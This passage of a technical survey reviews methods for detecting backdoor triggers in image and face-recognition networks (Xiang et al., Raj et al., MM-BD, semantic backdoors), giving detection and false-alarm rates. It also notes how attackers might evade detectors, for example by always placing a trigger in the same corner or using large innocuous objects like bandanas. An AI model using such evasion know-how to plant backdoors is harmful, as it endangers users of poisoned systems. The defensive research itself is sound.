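They suggest a lower threshold for defenders with too few images. That seems backwards, because the detector raises an alarm when $\rho^*$ is above the threshold, so a lower threshold would produce more false alarms. A higher threshold or smaller squares would make more sense.

Similar classes can also cause false alarms. If a network often confuses two breeds of dog, a small pattern may be enough to make it classify one as the other, even without a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues propose correcting for the network's errors on clean images. The problem probably gets worse as the number of classes grows, since the detector uses the largest average, and a dataset with 1,000 classes produces nearly a million averages, any of which could be high.

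An attacker might escape the detector by always putting the object in the same place. The network trained with the butterfly only in the bottom left corner hardly responded to it elsewhere, so a detector that searches a square in the top left corner might find nothing. Xiang and colleagues do not report testing the detector on that network. They regard a fixed position as a weakness of the attack. This is true for a real object, but someone who edits image files can put the butterfly in the same corner every time. The defender could try several positions, which would increase the computation in proportion to the number tried.

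Large objects pose a similar problem if the network has learned to rely on their full extent. A wider square would fit more of the object, but it would also help the search between innocent classes, since the optimiser could eventually draw something like a dog in it. Xiang and colleagues argue that a trigger that needs a wider square is probably too large to look innocent. This argument is less convincing for faces, because a bandana covers a large area and still looks ordinary.

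### Matching the pattern to real objects

The square the detector finds usually doesn't help a guard know what to look for. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2021) try to name the object itself. Their method recovers a raw pattern, which may not resemble any object, then compares it with pictures of hats, glasses and other things people wear.

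For a suspected target $t$, the first stage solves

$$\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(f_\theta(x+v), t)\big] + \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(v) + \lambda_2 \|v\|_1.$$

The first term is the average loss over clean faces. The total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it favours smooth patches over scattered dots. The last term keeps the pattern from spreading over the whole image.

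In the second stage, the method slides each object in the store across the raw pattern at several sizes. For each size, it finds the position where the sum of squared pixel differences is smallest. It then pastes the object onto clean faces at that position, counts how many the network assigns to the target class, and keeps the size with the highest count. Finally, it ranks the objects by success rate. To check a network whose target is unknown, the defender repeats the process for every class and flags the network if any object's success rate exceeds a chosen threshold.

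The researchers trained 50 backdoored networks, each with a different pair of sunglasses, bow tie, false moustache, hat or mask as its trigger. They used the same network design and the same 1,283 people as Chen and colleagues, and blended the objects into 500 training images per network at ratios of 0.2 to 0.4. The defender's store held 50 objects similar to the attacker's but not identical. In a second test, they added 101 objects unrelated to faces. In a third test, ten networks responded only when two objects appeared together, such as a red hat and a blue bow tie.

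The table compares the method with a brute-force search that pastes every object at many positions and sizes. A match means an object of the right type and colour was among the top five. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Match, two stages | Match, brute force | Best object works over 80% of the time, two stages | Same, brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object, store of 50 | 74 | 56 | 92 | 82 |
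| One object, store of 151 | 68 | 38 | 96 | 84 |
| Two objects together | 20 | 0 | 80 | 10 |

The raw pattern is a useful guide, especially when the store is large or the trigger has two parts. With two objects, however, a 20% match means that only two of ten networks matched.

In many networks, the method found an object that triggered the backdoor but wasn't the one the attacker had chosen. Raj and colleagues regard these objects as extra triggers that the attacker created by accident. Sun and colleagues had likewise used poisoned networks to find other patches that worked. But the method doesn't require a hat to sit on the head, so some of the objects it finds might not work when worn normally.

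The method is much weaker at detecting whether a network has a backdoor. The researchers tested it on ten clean and ten backdoored networks, repeated the test ten times and averaged the results. At a threshold of 80%, it flagged 94% of the backdoored networks but also half of the clean ones. The researchers suggest that the false alarms reveal unintended backdoors, which may be true, but a buyer would still have to reject half of all clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in 54 flagged networks would have one.

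Raj and colleagues' method runs one search per class, so it needs 1,283 searches for 1,283 people, compared with 1.6 million pairs for Xiang and colleagues' detector. But it returns to the assumption that the trigger works on everyone. It also depends on a store that covers the objects an attacker might use. The range of things people can wear on their faces is limited, but a store for ordinary photographs would also have to cover objects such as bugs, gas tanks and marmots. Raj and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

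### Looking at scores instead of patterns

Wang, Xiang and colleagues gave up searching for the trigger altogether. Their detector, MM-BD, needs no clean images and makes no assumption about how the attacker inserted the trigger. Let $g_c(x)$ be the network's raw score for class $c$, before it turns the scores into probabilities. For each class, the defender starts from random noise and looks for the image on which that class wins by the widest margin:

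$$r_c = \max_x \Big[ g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x) \Big].$$

The target class of a backdoor should have an unusually large margin. Real birds differ from one another, but a trigger looks the same in every poisoned picture, so the network learns to respond to it very strongly. A linear classifier with an additive trigger $u$ shows the effect. Suppose that training gives every image a margin of at least $\tau$ for its label. Then a clean source image satisfies $g_s(x) - g_t(x) \geq \tau$, and its poisoned copy satisfies $g_t(x+u) - g_s(x+u) \geq \tau$. If scores are weighted sums of pixel values, adding the two gives

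$$g_t(u) - g_s(u) \geq 2\tau.$$

The trigger alone has to favour the target by twice the margin, because it must first cancel the evidence for the source class.

To decide whether the largest margin $r_{\max}$ is suspicious, the defender fits a distribution $H_0$ to the margins of the other classes and computes

$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}.$$

The detector flags the network if $p$ is below 0.05. With ten classes, a margin that exceeds 99% of the fitted distribution gives $p = 0.09$, which is too high to flag the network, while one that exceeds 99.9% gives $p = 0.009$, which is low enough.

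The table shows how often the detector caught pasted patches in CIFAR-10 networks and named the right target, in per cent.

| Networks | MM-BD | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Small pattern, one source class | 90 | 93 |
| Small pattern, nine source classes | 100 | 97 |
| One-colour patch, one source class | 77 | 90 |
| One-colour patch, nine source classes | 100 | 77 |
| Clean networks wrongly flagged | 13 | 43 |

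Neural Cleanse did much better here with a single source class than it had on the nine everyday objects, but its 43% false-alarm rate removes most of the benefit. MM-BD was also much faster, taking 27 seconds for ten classes and about eight minutes for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, where Neural Cleanse took three hours.

None of these patches was an everyday object. The argument for a large margin applies better to a pasted bug, which is identical in every picture, than to real sunglasses photographed from many angles. But the detector can still work when the trigger varies. It caught eight of ten networks whose triggers a generator had computed separately for each image.

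Some backdoors have no compact pattern to find. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that assign a whole foreign category of unaltered photographs to the target class. The researchers tested K-Arm, a successor to Neural Cleanse that can search pair by pair for small triggers, on six groups of 28 networks, half of them backdoored. It misjudged nine of the 28 in one group and did no better than chance in the other five.

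Their own method compares a suspicious network's outputs with those of 14 clean and 14 backdoored networks that the tester has trained. With their chosen distance measure, its best result for normally trained networks of one common design, ResNet-18, was two errors in 28. It made no errors on two other designs, or on some of the ResNet-18 groups trained to resist small perturbations. But the tester needs the clean training data and the exact training procedure, so the method suits an authority that orders a network from a training company to check the company, but not somebody who has downloaded a finished network.

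### Tests on real photographs

Xiang et al., Wang et al. and Raj et al. all edited their triggers into image files. Neural Cleanse is the only pattern search discussed here that researchers have tried on networks trained with photographed objects. It did badly on networks trained with Wenger et al.'s photographs of volunteers and on those trained with the relabelled photographs in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*.

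The pair-by-pair search might do better, and ten volunteers would give it only 90 pairs to test. The position of the square could matter more than it did for the butterfly, because Wenger and colleagues found that objects beside the face make poor triggers. The detector found the celebrity sunglasses with the square in the top left corner, but placing the square on the face would be safer.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy came a little closer to testing with real objects. Their method checks incoming pictures and repaints suspicious regions. They tested it on a simulated "physical" attack, in which an image editor drew objects into small patches of ImageNet photographs. The attack's success rate fell from 91.6% to 5.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 78.7%. The method skips regions larger than a quarter of the picture. With no limit, about 11% of attacks on ImageNet pictures still succeeded,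 compared with 3% at a limit of 30%. Repainting a single region takes nearly six seconds with their best image generator, which is slow for a door camera.

Dao and colleagues attacked face recognition by poisoning the training data with correctly labelled portraits, and they used real photographs at test time. They tried eight defences, none of which searches the network for an object. Their percentages imply 37 poisoned portraits. Spectral Signatures removed 36 of them, along with a fifth of the clean images, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to zero. Activation Clustering removed 23 and a related filter, SPECTRE, removed 27, but the success rate stayed at 99.7% in both cases. Of the four checks on incoming pictures, three caught none of the faces with the trigger, and the fourth caught 80% of them but also stopped 65% of ordinary faces.

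Spectral Signatures did far better here than on Wenger and colleagues' photographs. The poisoned portraits made up only a tenth of the target class, so they were the kind of minority the method is designed to find, although they also differed from the photographs in containing computed pixel changes instead of an object. A pair-by-pair search could be a useful second check against this attack, because the attack works mainly for one source person and the object never appears in the training images.
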